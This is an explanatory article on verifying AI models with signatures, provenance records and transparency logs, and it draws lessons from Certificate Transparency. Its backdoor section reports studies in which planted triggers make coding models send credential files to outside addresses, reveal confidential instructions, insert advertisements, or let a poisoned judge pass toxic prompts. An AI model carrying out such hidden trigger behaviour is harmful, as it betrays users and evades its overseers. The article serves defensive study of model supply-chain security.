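# Verifying the integrity of AI models and agents with provenance records and transparency logs

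## What it means to verify a model

A trained AI model is a set of files. The largest hold the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Smaller ones hold settings and sometimes program code. People share these files like other software, and a copy with altered weights can load, run and answer most questions just as the original does. Verifying a model means checking by calculation, rather than trusting the supplier, that the files are the ones their publisher meant to release. If the publisher has kept records, verification can also cover how the model was made. The methods come from software distribution and web security: hash functions, digital signatures, signed records of how a file was made, and public logs in which nobody can change an old entry without being detected.

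### From training data to product

Building and distributing a model takes several steps, and each gives somebody a chance to change it. Google (2025), announcing the first stable version of a software library for signing models, described the three usual stages: one organisation trains a large general-purpose model, a second team fine-tunes it (trains it further for a narrower task), and the result goes into an application. Between stages, the model is stored on a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle where people publish and download models. Other steps include collecting training data and quantizing the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine.

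| Step | Who usually does it | How the model can change there |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer, or outside dataset publishers | Someone plants altered examples in the training set |
| Training | The developer | An insider or intruder alters the code, the run, or a software library that the run depends on |
| Release | The developer | Someone with stolen credentials uploads a different file |
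| Storage on a hub | The hub's operator | The operator, or an intruder, swaps the stored file |
| Fine-tuning | Another company, or a hobbyist | Further training rewrites weights, for good or ill |
| Compression | Often a third party | Quantization rewrites the weights, and can hide an extra edit |
| Deployment | The maker of the product | The product loads a look-alike or an altered copy |

This way of looking at models borrows from ordinary software. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a framework for securing how programs are built, maps the points between a programmer and a user where an attacker can interfere. The position paper *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) applies the same map to models. Training data correspond to the outside libraries a program relies on, training code to source code, the training run to the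 build, and the finished model to the program that people install. The slides for the paper mark eight points of attack, from an unauthorised change to the training code to a user picking up a compromised model. The paper cites press reports that ByteDance fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with a training run. Researchers also found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which could have let strangers upload files under other people's names.

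Fine-tuning and compression make models hard to verify because both deliberately change the weights. A check that the file still matches the original will fail for an honest fine-tuned version as well as for a sabotaged one. Fine-tuned versions are the norm on model hubs. Constellation Research quotes a 2026 Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Compression causes the same problem. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that people who run models on their own machines typically load a quantized file, not the full-precision weights that the developer signed. The developer's signature on the original therefore cannot cover later versions. Each party that changes the model has to sign its own output, and somebody has to be able to check that the output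 came from the input.

### One file, one signature

Suppose a lab wants to publish a 16-gigabyte weights file. It first runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns an input of any length into a short output called a digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is always 256 bits long, and people usually write it as 64 characters. Changing any bit of the input in practice produces a very different digest. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Some 16-gigabyte files must share a digest, because there are far more such files than 256-bit digests, but nobody knows how to find two that do.

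The lab then signs the digest *d*. It holds a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes. It computes a signature *s* from the private key and *d*, which only the holder of the private key can do. It uploads the file and *s* to a hub.

A user downloads both. She computes a digest, *d′*, from the bytes she received and runs a verification routine on *d′*, *s* and the lab's public key. The routine accepts only if the holder of the private key signed exactly *d′*. If someone at the hub has altered even one weight, *d′* differs from *d* and the check fails. An intruder can compute the altered file's digest but cannot sign it without the private key.

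The signature matters because a bare digest is only as trustworthy as its source. Whoever can replace a file on a web page can often replace the digest printed beside it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) gives the example of Go, a programming language whose tools record a package's digest at the first download and compare later downloads with it. This check works well unless the first download was already malicious. Unmaintained digests cause a different problem. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on hidden behaviour planted in neural networks, reports that the digest listed for a published model called Network in Network did not match the file. The listed digest had changed once, and neither version matched. The researchers guessed that the publisher had updated the model and forgotten to update the digest, which is plausible, but a downloader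 could not have distinguished this from tampering. They recommended that model repositories require digital signatures.

Signing still requires a trustworthy starting point, because the user needs the right public key. If an attacker can pass off his own key as the lab's, his signatures will pass every later check. The advantage is that one key per publisher is easier to get right than one digest per file.

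Integrity means that a model is exactly the one its publisher meant to release. Her check tests slightly less than that, because it shows only that the model matches the file on the lab's disk when it was signed. If someone altered the weights before then, the signature covers the altered file and every user's check succeeds. Guidance from the cyber-security agencies of eight countries, published by New Zealand's NCSC as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, recommends digests and signatures for models and datasets but notes the same limitation: they verify a file against its source and don't cover changes made before publication.

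The lab can also keep provenance, a record of where the model came from and how it was made. It might write down that the file with digest *d* came out of training run 41, from a certain version of the code and a dataset with digest *e*. If the lab signs that statement, it becomes an attestation. The user can then check that the lab made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but not that it is true. In *S3C2 Summit 2024-09*, Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2025) record a day of discussion among 12 software-security practitioners from nine companies, who regarded this problem as unsolved because producers usually vouch for the security of their own build process, and what they attest can be misleading or invented.

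### Four questions in one

The question "can I trust this model?" in Google's announcement includes at least four questions: who published the model, whether it is unchanged, how it was made, and whether it behaves well. Four incidents in SLSA's list of attacks on ordinary software show how different these questions are.

An attacker once uploaded a malicious package under a name similar to that of Browserify, a JavaScript tool, so that people would install it by mistake. This kind of attack works when users are mistaken about who published a package. A signature identifies the key or account that signed the package, which helps users who know whose signature to expect, but an impostor can also produce a valid signature.

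An attacker used leaked credentials to place a malicious file where customers of Codecov, a company that makes tools for testing code, downloaded its files. The customers were downloading from the right publisher, but the file had changed. Signatures are designed to detect such changes, but they work only if the attacker has not also stolen the signing key and customers check the signatures.

The SolarWinds attackers broke into the system that built the company's software and added hidden code during each build, so a signature applied afterwards would cover the hidden code as well. Verifying how a product was made requires provenance records from a build system that makes them hard for an intruder to falsify.

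SpySheriff, finally, claimed to remove spyware but was itself malicious. A user could have confirmed the publisher, the file and the build, and still have installed something harmful. For a model, evidence of good behaviour comes from testing, but ordinary tests can miss a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs).

A signature therefore shows whether the file has changed since signing and identifies the publisher, but only by the name on the key. It gives no direct evidence on the other two questions. PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, the documentation of the main public index of Python packages, states that an attestation shows where a package came from, but the user must still decide whether to trust that source. In its example, an attestation for a package called sampleproject proves that the package came unmodified from the code repository pypa/sampleproject.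 The user's software can also use the attestation, without judging whether the source is trustworthy, to raise an alarm if the next release comes from a different repository or has no attestation.

Google goes further, claiming in its announcement that signing and checking at every step "guarantees that each model user can trust the model", assuming the training infrastructure is sound. The procedure guarantees only that each user has the developer's model. A developer with sound infrastructure can still train on poisoned data it collected in good faith, or can itself be malicious, like the developer of SpySheriff.

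### The case for checking, and the case against

Models need verification because a downloader currently has to rely on the model card shown on the hub, a page on which the publisher describes the model, its uses and its risks. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that nothing prevents the publisher from lying on this page. Even if the card is honest, an intruder can swap the weights and leave the card unchanged.

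The downloader also can't spot the swap by inspecting the file. A reviewer can read a changed line of source code, but a weights file is billions of numbers with no recognisable individual meaning, which is why Google calls models uninspectable. Comparing two versions shows which numbers differ but very little about what the difference does, and it requires a trustworthy original. The eight agencies also warn that malicious modifications can be hard to detect before testing.

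One bad file could cause widespread damage. Hugging Face (2026) reports that its site has more than 2 million public models, and that the 200 most popular, or 0.01%, account for 49.6% of all downloads. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* reports that one small model for comparing sentences had 255.4 million downloads in a July 2026 snapshot. These figures overstate the number of people exposed, because each file request counts as a download and one automated system can make thousands. Downloads are still concentrated in a few models, however. This also makes the remedy easier, since signatures on 200 models would cover about half of all downloads.

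The check takes little time. Hashing and signing a 30-gigabyte model takes about a second and a half on a large server, and verifying the signature itself adds milliseconds.

Skipping an easy test is hard to defend when it can catch a change that nobody would otherwise notice in files that many people depend on. This argument is strongest for the hub and the download, and weakest for the training run, when the signature does not yet exist.

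Meiklejohn and colleagues discuss the most reasonable opposing view, which is that supply-chain attacks are not the most urgent problem facing open models, that the tools and ecosystem are still changing too fast to settle on a solution, and that any workable solution would add too much overhead. They answer the objection about overhead with their measurements of signing. In response to the objection about the pace of change, they propose that hubs adopt signing first, with no changes to training frameworks. This is a good answer because a digest can be computed for a file regardless of what produced it, so signing still works when training frameworks change.

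Their argument for urgency is weaker. They say that attackers are already exploiting these weaknesses, but several of the cases they list involve impostors or malware uploaded from an attacker's own account, and a signature stops those only when the user knows who should have signed the model. Human effort also seems to have held signing back more than computing time has. Hugging Face already lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage, yet fewer than 2% of the models on the hub carry such signatures. A scheme that hubs turn on by default might be used more widely, but one that relies on each publisher to opt in probably would not.

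### What "immutable" means

Meiklejohn and colleagues also concede that technical measures may be unable to prevent attacks on model integrity, since so many of them depend on deceiving people or stealing credentials. They aim to detect attacks instead. The word "immutable", which appears constantly in this field, should likewise be read to mean that changes can be detected, not that they are impossible. Transparency.dev's *Trust your data with a tamper-evident log*, written by a community of developers who build such logs, describes a "tamper-evident" log as holding an "immutable" history, as though the two words meant the same thing.

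A log operator or an intruder can edit the log's bytes on disk. But the operator has already handed out a digest that covers the entire log, and the edited log no longer matches it, so anyone who kept the earlier digest can expose the edit. Signed models work the same way. Anyone can alter a copy, but the altered copy then fails the signature check. Even blockchains, which people often call immutable, can lose their newest blocks to a longer competing chain. "Immutable" properly means that changes can be detected, which requires a person or a program to keep the old digest and compare it with the current data.

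A transparency log also doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was added. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that "lies can also be recorded in logs", and compares a log that nobody reads to a shop's security camera with nobody watching the screen, which is useful for working out afterwards how a theft happened. Who can check an entry depends on what it records. If a log records signatures, only the owner of the signing identity can tell whether a signature was really theirs, so if a publisher never looks at the log, nobody makes that check for the people who download the model.

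## How one unsafe model spreads: a study of 16,977 flagged models

A public warning, like a transparency log, helps only if someone reads it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched other people's software for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of these models in public code, and traced flagged models into software packages, fine-tuned models and working applications.

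### Collecting and tracing the models

The list came from Insights DB, where the security company Protect AI publishes its scans of Hugging Face. By April 2025, it held 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories, the folders where people publish models or code.

Most of the relevant warnings concern deserialization, the process of turning a saved file back into a working object. Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it. Other warnings concern unsafe operations that execute later, while the model is running. The database also has a category for backdoors, which it defines as changes to a model's structure that produce the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs.

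The researchers searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for files containing a flagged model's exact name. They then listed the packages that the matching projects publish. On Hugging Face, they read the "base model" tags, where publishers name the model they started from, and searched the code of Spaces, which are applications people can use in a web browser.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
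|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derived models with 22,963 downloads |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The GitHub figure includes many harmless uses. The flagged model with the most references, 976 in 350 repositories, is one Hugging Face made for testing software, and it rarely reaches a product. But the search missed private code and programs that assemble a model's name while running. Four flagged models account for about half of the 419 derivatives.

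### One classifier, step by step

The study's main example is distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student, a small model that judges the sentiment of a text, such as whether a review is favourable. Nguyen and colleagues shorten its name to lxyuan/distilbert-student. It has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because loading its pickle file could run arbitrary code.

The model first spreads when programmers type its name into their code. The researchers found 594 such references in 449 repositories, including Spark NLP, a library for processing text, and Activepieces, a tool for building automated workflows. Activepieces uses the model in a plug-in that classifies text, and publishes its code as a container image, a ready-to-run bundle that a company can install without looking at the source. In all, five repositories publish production images that include the model.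 A company that installs one of these images did not choose the model and may not know it is there.

The study lists 24 versions of the model that other developers have fine-tuned, which have been downloaded 11,925 times in total. Only four of these have moved to Safetensors, a newer file format that holds numbers and no executable instructions. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, and several set off warnings about pickle.

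Finally, 82 Spaces use the model, and some of them load the original file directly. If that file contained harmful instructions, they could run on Hugging Face's servers as part of an application open to the public.

The fine-tuned versions are weaker evidence of spread than they look. A fine-tuning program normally loads the parent's weights into memory, trains them and writes a new file. Malicious instructions in the parent's file would run on the fine-tuner's computer but would not normally end up in the child's file. The child inherits the weights, and often the risky format. A backdoor in the weights would pass from parent to child more easily than the kind of flaw the scanner usually finds.

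A flag also means only that a file could be unsafe, not that it has harmed anyone. The scanner labels files like this one as confirmed malicious, but Nguyen and colleagues report no attack through this file and caution that automatic labels can be unreliable. A program that contains the model's name may never load the model.

The family tree can also be unreliable because publishers write the tags themselves and can leave them out or get them wrong. The number of models derived from Alibaba's Qwen depends heavily on the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. By August, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*.

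### What developers' code leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues also examined how programs load flagged models. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, and turned each file into a graph showing how the model's name moves through the program. An algorithm then found recurring patterns in the graphs. In the simplest pattern, the name goes straight into a loading function. In others, it passes through a variable or a function the developer wrote.

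Some programs load the model only if a condition holds. In every pattern the researchers examined, the condition served a practical purpose, such as choosing which model to load or checking whether a copy was already on the disk. They found no pattern in which the code compared a digest, checked a signature or otherwise confirmed where the model came from.

This doesn't prove that nobody checked, because a company might vet a model before a programmer writes its name in code, and a framework might apply its own protections. But the researchers identified 533 places where code loaded a pickle-flagged model in a way that could trigger the flaw. In 272 of them, the loading function lacked a safeguard, and in the other 261, the developer had omitted or disabled an available one.

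The same analysis shows that programs built with Keras, TensorFlow and several other frameworks fetch their models through the same few Hugging Face download functions. Nguyen and colleagues propose adding warnings or approval steps to these functions. A signature check there would cover thousands of programs whose developers would not add one themselves.

### Backdoors that survive retraining

Of the flagged models in the code analysis, 289 had warnings that the researchers could match to the way programs loaded them, and none of those warnings was for a backdoor. The study therefore maps the routes by which a backdoored model could spread, but doesn't document a case of one spreading. Testing whether the hidden behaviour would persist along these routes requires laboratory experiments.

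Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three open Qwen coding models with about 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. When a particular comment appeared in the code a model was working on, the model issued a command that sent a file of credentials to an outside address. The researchers then trained each model further, as an unsuspecting developer would. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 clean records of programming work, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to how well it scores on tasks. They tested each version on 100 situations containing the trigger comment.

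| Model | Backdoor when planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Hardened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a difference of one or two points means little. The trigger never appears in clean training data, so the backdoor fades only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. The version that the researchers had hardened against later training still worked about three-quarters of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model. That model solved as many ordinary programming problems as the one with the plain backdoor.

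The 30-billion-parameter model is a less convincing threat. Planting the backdoor cut its success rate on a standard set of programming problems from 33.7% to 6.7%, and a developer who compared it with the clean original would surely notice the drop.

More of the backdoor survived in other experiments. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that made a model reveal its confidential instructions still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for one built from a clean base, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025), a simple backdoor's effectiveness fell from 100% to 70% after clean training on the task it targeted. Typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness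 over several rounds of training.

Deliberate cleaning works better than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted a second backdoor, known to the defender, to try to overwrite the unknown one. Across 115 experiments with an 8-billion-weight model, this erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Training the model to drop the known backdoor then removed almost all the rest. This is encouraging for a developer who suspects a problem, but ordinary fine-tuning includes neither step.

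An attacker may not need a high success rate. If a backdoor works 7% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is 1 − 0.93³⁰, or about 89%.

### Models that teach or grade other models

A model can also influence another without passing on its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the answers of a larger "teacher". In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored teachers using a popular public set of instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, but the students did so less than 6% of the time. The triggers were rare in the instructions, so the teachers almost never showed the students the hidden behaviour. When the researchers designed backdoors to transfer, some students gave harmful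 answers about 60% of the time.

A bias that appears in everyday answers transfers much more readily. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) added 25 poisoned examples to a teacher's training data, 0.25% of the total. One version of the attack made the model insert an advertisement into summaries of product reviews. When the attack targeted a single task, the teacher gave biased answers 69.4% of the time and its student 76.9%. The student had plenty of biased examples to learn from. A person reading the training data might spot them too, although the automatic filters the researchers tried did not.

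Developers also use models as judges, to label training data, filter out harmful requests or score other models. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) poisoned 10% of the training data for a model that screens for toxic text, and the model then let toxic prompts through 89% of the time. Ten percent is a large share of the data for an outsider to control. Merging the weights of several models reduced the attack's success to nearly zero.

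Comparing files can't uncover any of these links, because a student's weights don't have to resemble its teacher's, and the models a judge graded don't contain a copy of the judge. To find the models that a bad teacher or judge affected, an investigator would need provenance records that name it, preferably by digest.

The final step is often ordinary software acting on a model's output. A workflow tool could use a sentiment score to decide which department receives a complaint, without anyone reading the text. The coding agents in Zhan and colleagues' experiments issue commands themselves, so a bad output can immediately become a bad action.

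### Why users of one model fail together

Suppose ten banks use ten independent models, each of which wrongly rejects a given applicant with probability 5%. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 5%. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but with a shared model every bank wrongly rejects the same people.

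Economists and computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of a shared model as perfectly correlated, but this is strictly true only if its users give it the same inputs and settings.

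Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring with real résumés in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Each firm ranked the same applicants for a job and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms picked their language models at random from a pool of 20, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter, and the other 75% would get no interviews.

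The middle figure suggests that even different models make similar mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenge this kind of measurement. Once they allowed for some questions being harder than others, much of the apparent agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed. But they also showed that this correction can hide real similarity when all the models in the comparison are alike, so it remains unsettled how similar the models' mistakes are.

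The dispute is about separately trained models. No statistical argument is needed for copies of the same file, because a trigger that works on one copy should work on the others if users run them the same way.

Variety also has drawbacks. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, firms hired best when they used the newest models, which were more accurate than a random selection but made more similar mistakes. Asking everyone to use a different model could therefore leave some with a worse one. Checking the popular models carefully seems a better use of effort.

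Covering half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 could take up to about 2,900 signed models, only about 0.15% of the hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) attributes 49.6% of downloads to 2,875 models, those that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week of that period. Hugging Face's report, which used the paper as a source for several charts, gives the same percentage for just the top 200 models, which looks like a slip.

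Recent downloads may be more concentrated. According to Friedman, the top ten models accounted for 24.8% of downloads among the 3,000 most popular models in July 2026, and the top 100 accounted for 53.4%. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration fell for several years, then began to rise again in 2025.

Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per model per day, which reduces the inflation from automated downloads but doesn't eliminate it. For example, the automated tests of vLLM, a program for running language models, still download OPT-125M, a small model that few people use.

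### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these factors combine:

**bad decisions = deployments × decisions per day × share affected × days until detection**

In a hypothetical example, a backdoored classifier runs in 100 products, and fine-tuned versions of it run in another 300. Each product makes 1,000 decisions a day, and the trigger appears in 0.5% of inputs. The backdoor always works in the original, so 0.5% of its decisions are bad. In the fine-tuned versions it works 20% of the time, so 0.1% of their decisions are bad. The 20% is the survival rate for the 7-billion-parameter model in Zhan and colleagues' experiment, and the other numbers are invented.

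- Original: 100 × 1,000 × 0.005 = 500 bad decisions a day
- Fine-tuned versions: 300 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 300 bad decisions a day

The total is 800 bad decisions a day. Suppose it takes 45 days for anyone to discover the backdoor, and another 15 for the news to reach the companies running the model and its descendants. Over those 60 days, the model makes 48,000 bad decisions.

A log can shorten the time it takes to detect a backdoor, by an amount that depends on how the backdoor got in. It can't change how many decisions a product makes or how often the trigger appears.

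| Situation (invented numbers) | Days until discovery | Further days until users know | Bad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 45 | 15 | 48,000 |
| Attacker signs the altered file with a stolen key; the publisher monitors the log | 1 | 3 | 3,200 |
| Backdoor was present before the publisher signed; the log also records descendants | 45 | 3 | 38,400 |
| A log exists, but nobody reads it | 45 | 15 | 48,000 |

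If an attacker signs a model with a stolen key, the signature passes every user's check, but it also appears in the log as an entry that the publisher did not make. If the model already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it, the log entry is genuine and gives no sign of a problem. Someone must still find the backdoor by testing the model or investigating its behaviour, and the log helps only afterwards, by showing who needs a warning.

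Even that smaller saving requires fine-tuners to record the digest of the exact file they started from. The base-model tag on Hugging Face records a name, which stays the same when the model file changes.

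## Certificate Transparency: how a public log exposes false records

The best evidence on how quickly a public log exposes a false record comes from the web, where Chrome began requiring some certificates to be publicly logged in 2015. Organisations called certificate authorities issue certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular website. When a browser connects to google.com, the server presents its certificate, and the browser checks that an authority it trusts has signed it. Someone with a false certificate for google.com who can also redirect a user's traffic can pose as Google and read the user's mail.

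In 2011, browsers trusted about 600 certificate authorities and accepted a certificate for any site from any of them, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency. Google could pick a careful authority for its own certificates, but a careless one could still issue a certificate in Google's name.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traces how an intruder entered the public web servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011 and by 1 July had tunnelled through to the servers that issued certificates. The intruder produced the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete.

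DigiNotar's staff noticed the false certificates on 19 July, when they repaired a routine test that compared the certificates issued with the company's administrative records. They revoked the ones they could find but did not promptly tell customers or the government. By the end of the month they believed they had contained the incident, but they had missed a certificate covering every address under google.com. In August, an attacker used it to intercept Google traffic on a large scale. Many browsers contact the authority that issued a certificate to check whether it is still valid, and the checks on this one came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected could be higher or lower, since people can share an address or use several.

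The attack became public on 28 August, 49 days after the first false certificate, when a customer of an Iranian internet provider posted a browser warning on a Google support forum. Chrome showed the warning because it had an extra built-in check for Google's own certificates.

DigiNotar kept its own logs mostly on servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering. The logs were therefore weak evidence of what the intruder had done and could not rule anything out. ENISA explains that without a full list of the false certificates, browser makers had to stop trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also broke legitimate Dutch websites. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

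### How a certificate gets into a log

Engineers responded by building Certificate Transparency, which keeps the record outside the authority's control. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling set out its second version in *RFC 9162*. Browsers still use the first, but the log is built the same way in both.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log's operator checks that the draft comes from an authority it accepts, then returns a signed timestamp. The timestamp is a promise to add the draft to the log within a fixed period, typically up to 24 hours. The authority puts the timestamps into the finished certificate, and the major browsers reject certificates without timestamps from at least two logs.

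| Role | Who does it on the web | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Usually the certificate authority, though anyone may submit | Sends certificates to the logs |
| Log operator | One of the seven or eight that a browser accepts | Adds entries, signs the state of the log and supplies proofs |
| User | A browser | Refuses certificates without enough signed timestamps |
| Monitor | The owner of a website, or a service it hires | Reads every new entry and looks for certificates the owner did not request |
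| Witness | Nobody in the browsers' present system | Checks that each new state of the log extends the last one, and co-signs it |

### A tree of eight entries

A log may hold billions of entries, so a user can't download it all to check one certificate. A Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs until only one is left, makes a much shorter check possible. Take a log with eight entries, d0 to d7. Let H be the hash function and let ‖ mean joining two strings of bytes end to end. The standard uses two formulas:

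- **Leaf:** L0 = H(0x00 ‖ d0), and likewise for the other entries
- **Node:** N = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), where left and right are the two digests below it

```
                      R8
              /                \
          N03                    N47
        /     \                /     \
     N01       N23          N45       N67
     / \       / \          / \       / \
   L0   L1   L2   L3      L4   L5   L6   L7
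```

N01 covers entries 0 and 1, N03 covers entries 0 to 3, and the root, R8, covers all eight. The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaf hashes from node hashes. Without them, someone could present the digests L0 ‖ L1 as an entry, because their hash would equal N01.

At regular intervals, the operator signs a short statement giving the time, the number of entries and the root. This statement is called a signed tree head, or a checkpoint in newer systems. Because it is signed, the operator can't later deny having issued it. The standard also limits how often an operator may issue tree heads, since an operator could track visitors by giving each one a different tree head.

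**Inclusion proof.** Suppose a user has entry d5 and a signed tree head containing R8. To show that d5 is in the log, the operator sends three digests: L4, N67 and N03. The user then calculates:

1. L5 = H(0x00 ‖ d5)
2. N45 = H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5)
3. N47 = H(0x01 ‖ N45 ‖ N67)
4. R8 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N47)

If the result matches the signed root, d5 is in the log. To make this check succeed for an entry that isn't in the log, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same digest.

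Each extra level of the tree adds one digest to the proof and doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A proof for a log with n entries therefore needs at most log₂ n digests, rounded up. Each SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes.

| Entries in the log | Digests in an inclusion proof, at most | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
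| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

**Consistency proof.** Suppose a monitor saved a tree head when the log had six entries. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left branch holds the largest power of two below that number, so six entries split into four and two. The old root was R6 = H(0x01 ‖ N03 ‖ N45).

To show that the eight-entry log extends the old one, the operator sends N03, N45 and N67. The monitor combines N03 and N45 and checks that the result is R6. It then combines N45 with N67 to get N47, combines N03 with N47, and checks that the result is R8. The same N03 and N45 went into both roots, so the first six entries have not changed. If the operator had replaced d2 in the meantime, N03 would be different in the new tree, and no single value of N03 would produce both roots. A consistency proof for a billion entries needs at most 31 digests.

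### What browsers leave out

Browsers rely on the signed timestamp, which shows only that a log's operator promised to add the certificate. They don't ask for inclusion proofs because a request would take time and reveal to the operator which site the user was visiting.

An authority that colluded with two log operators could exploit this gap by obtaining timestamps for a false certificate that never appeared in either log. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz and Künnemann (2026) modelled the system in Tamarin, a program that searches a protocol for attacks or proves that none exist within the model. They found that a monitor can reliably identify the authority responsible for a false certificate only if the log operators are honest.

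Chrome partly closes the gap by sending Google a random selection of the certificates encountered by users who opt in. Google then checks whether the logs contain them. Treitz and Künnemann proved that this exposes a dishonest authority even when the log operators are also dishonest, provided that Google checks honestly and the site's owner has supplied the correct details. If Chrome checks each certificate with probability *p*, the chance of catching an attack that sends *n* false certificates to these users is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, for example, an attack on 300 users would have a 95% chance of discovery, but an attack on one user would have a 1% chance. The method is therefore much better at detecting mass interception, like the attack in Iran, than surveillance of a single journalist.

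Logs for software can avoid the privacy problem because the publisher can attach the inclusion proof to the download. The user can check it offline without telling anyone what she downloaded. *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda's guide to adding a log to a small web service, describes the proof as working like a larger signature. Go's tools already check an inclusion proof for every package they download, and Sigstore, a project for signing open software, supplies proofs from its log.

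### Detection, not prevention

Log operators check that a certificate comes from a recognised authority, not that the website's owner asked for it, so a false certificate can have a valid inclusion proof. Valsorda points out that the proof also doesn't show that an entry is the newest one. With a log of models, an attacker could therefore give someone an old version with a known flaw, and its proof would still pass.

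The log also doesn't block a false certificate, which works as soon as the authority issues it with valid timestamps. Laurie and colleagues calculate that it can be used for up to twice the permitted delay before monitors can see it, or two days if the delay is 24 hours. Somebody must then notice it and persuade the authority to revoke it, and browsers may not learn of the revocation.

Even so, logs would have made the attack on DigiNotar's victims much harder, though they would not have kept the intruder out of DigiNotar's network. Browsers that required timestamps would have rejected an unlogged certificate for google.com. A logged one would have become public within about two days, so Google could have raised the alarm in July instead of at the end of August. The logs would also have supplied the missing list of false certificates, or at least of those that such browsers would accept.

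### Certificates that monitors caught and missed

Later incidents show how much the delay depends on whether anyone is watching.

| False certificate | First issued or used | Publicly reported | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| google.com, from DigiNotar's systems | 10 July 2011 | 28 August 2011 | 49 days | A user's browser warning |
| google.com, from Symantec | 14 September 2015 | 18 September 2015 | 4 days | Google found it in the logs |
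| jabber.ru, from Let's Encrypt | Probably 18 April 2023 | 20 October 2023 | About 6 months | The attacker let a certificate expire |
| 1.1.1.1, from Fina | 18 February 2024 | 1 September 2025 | More than 18 months | Outsiders reported it |

The DigiNotar row counts from the first false certificate of any kind.

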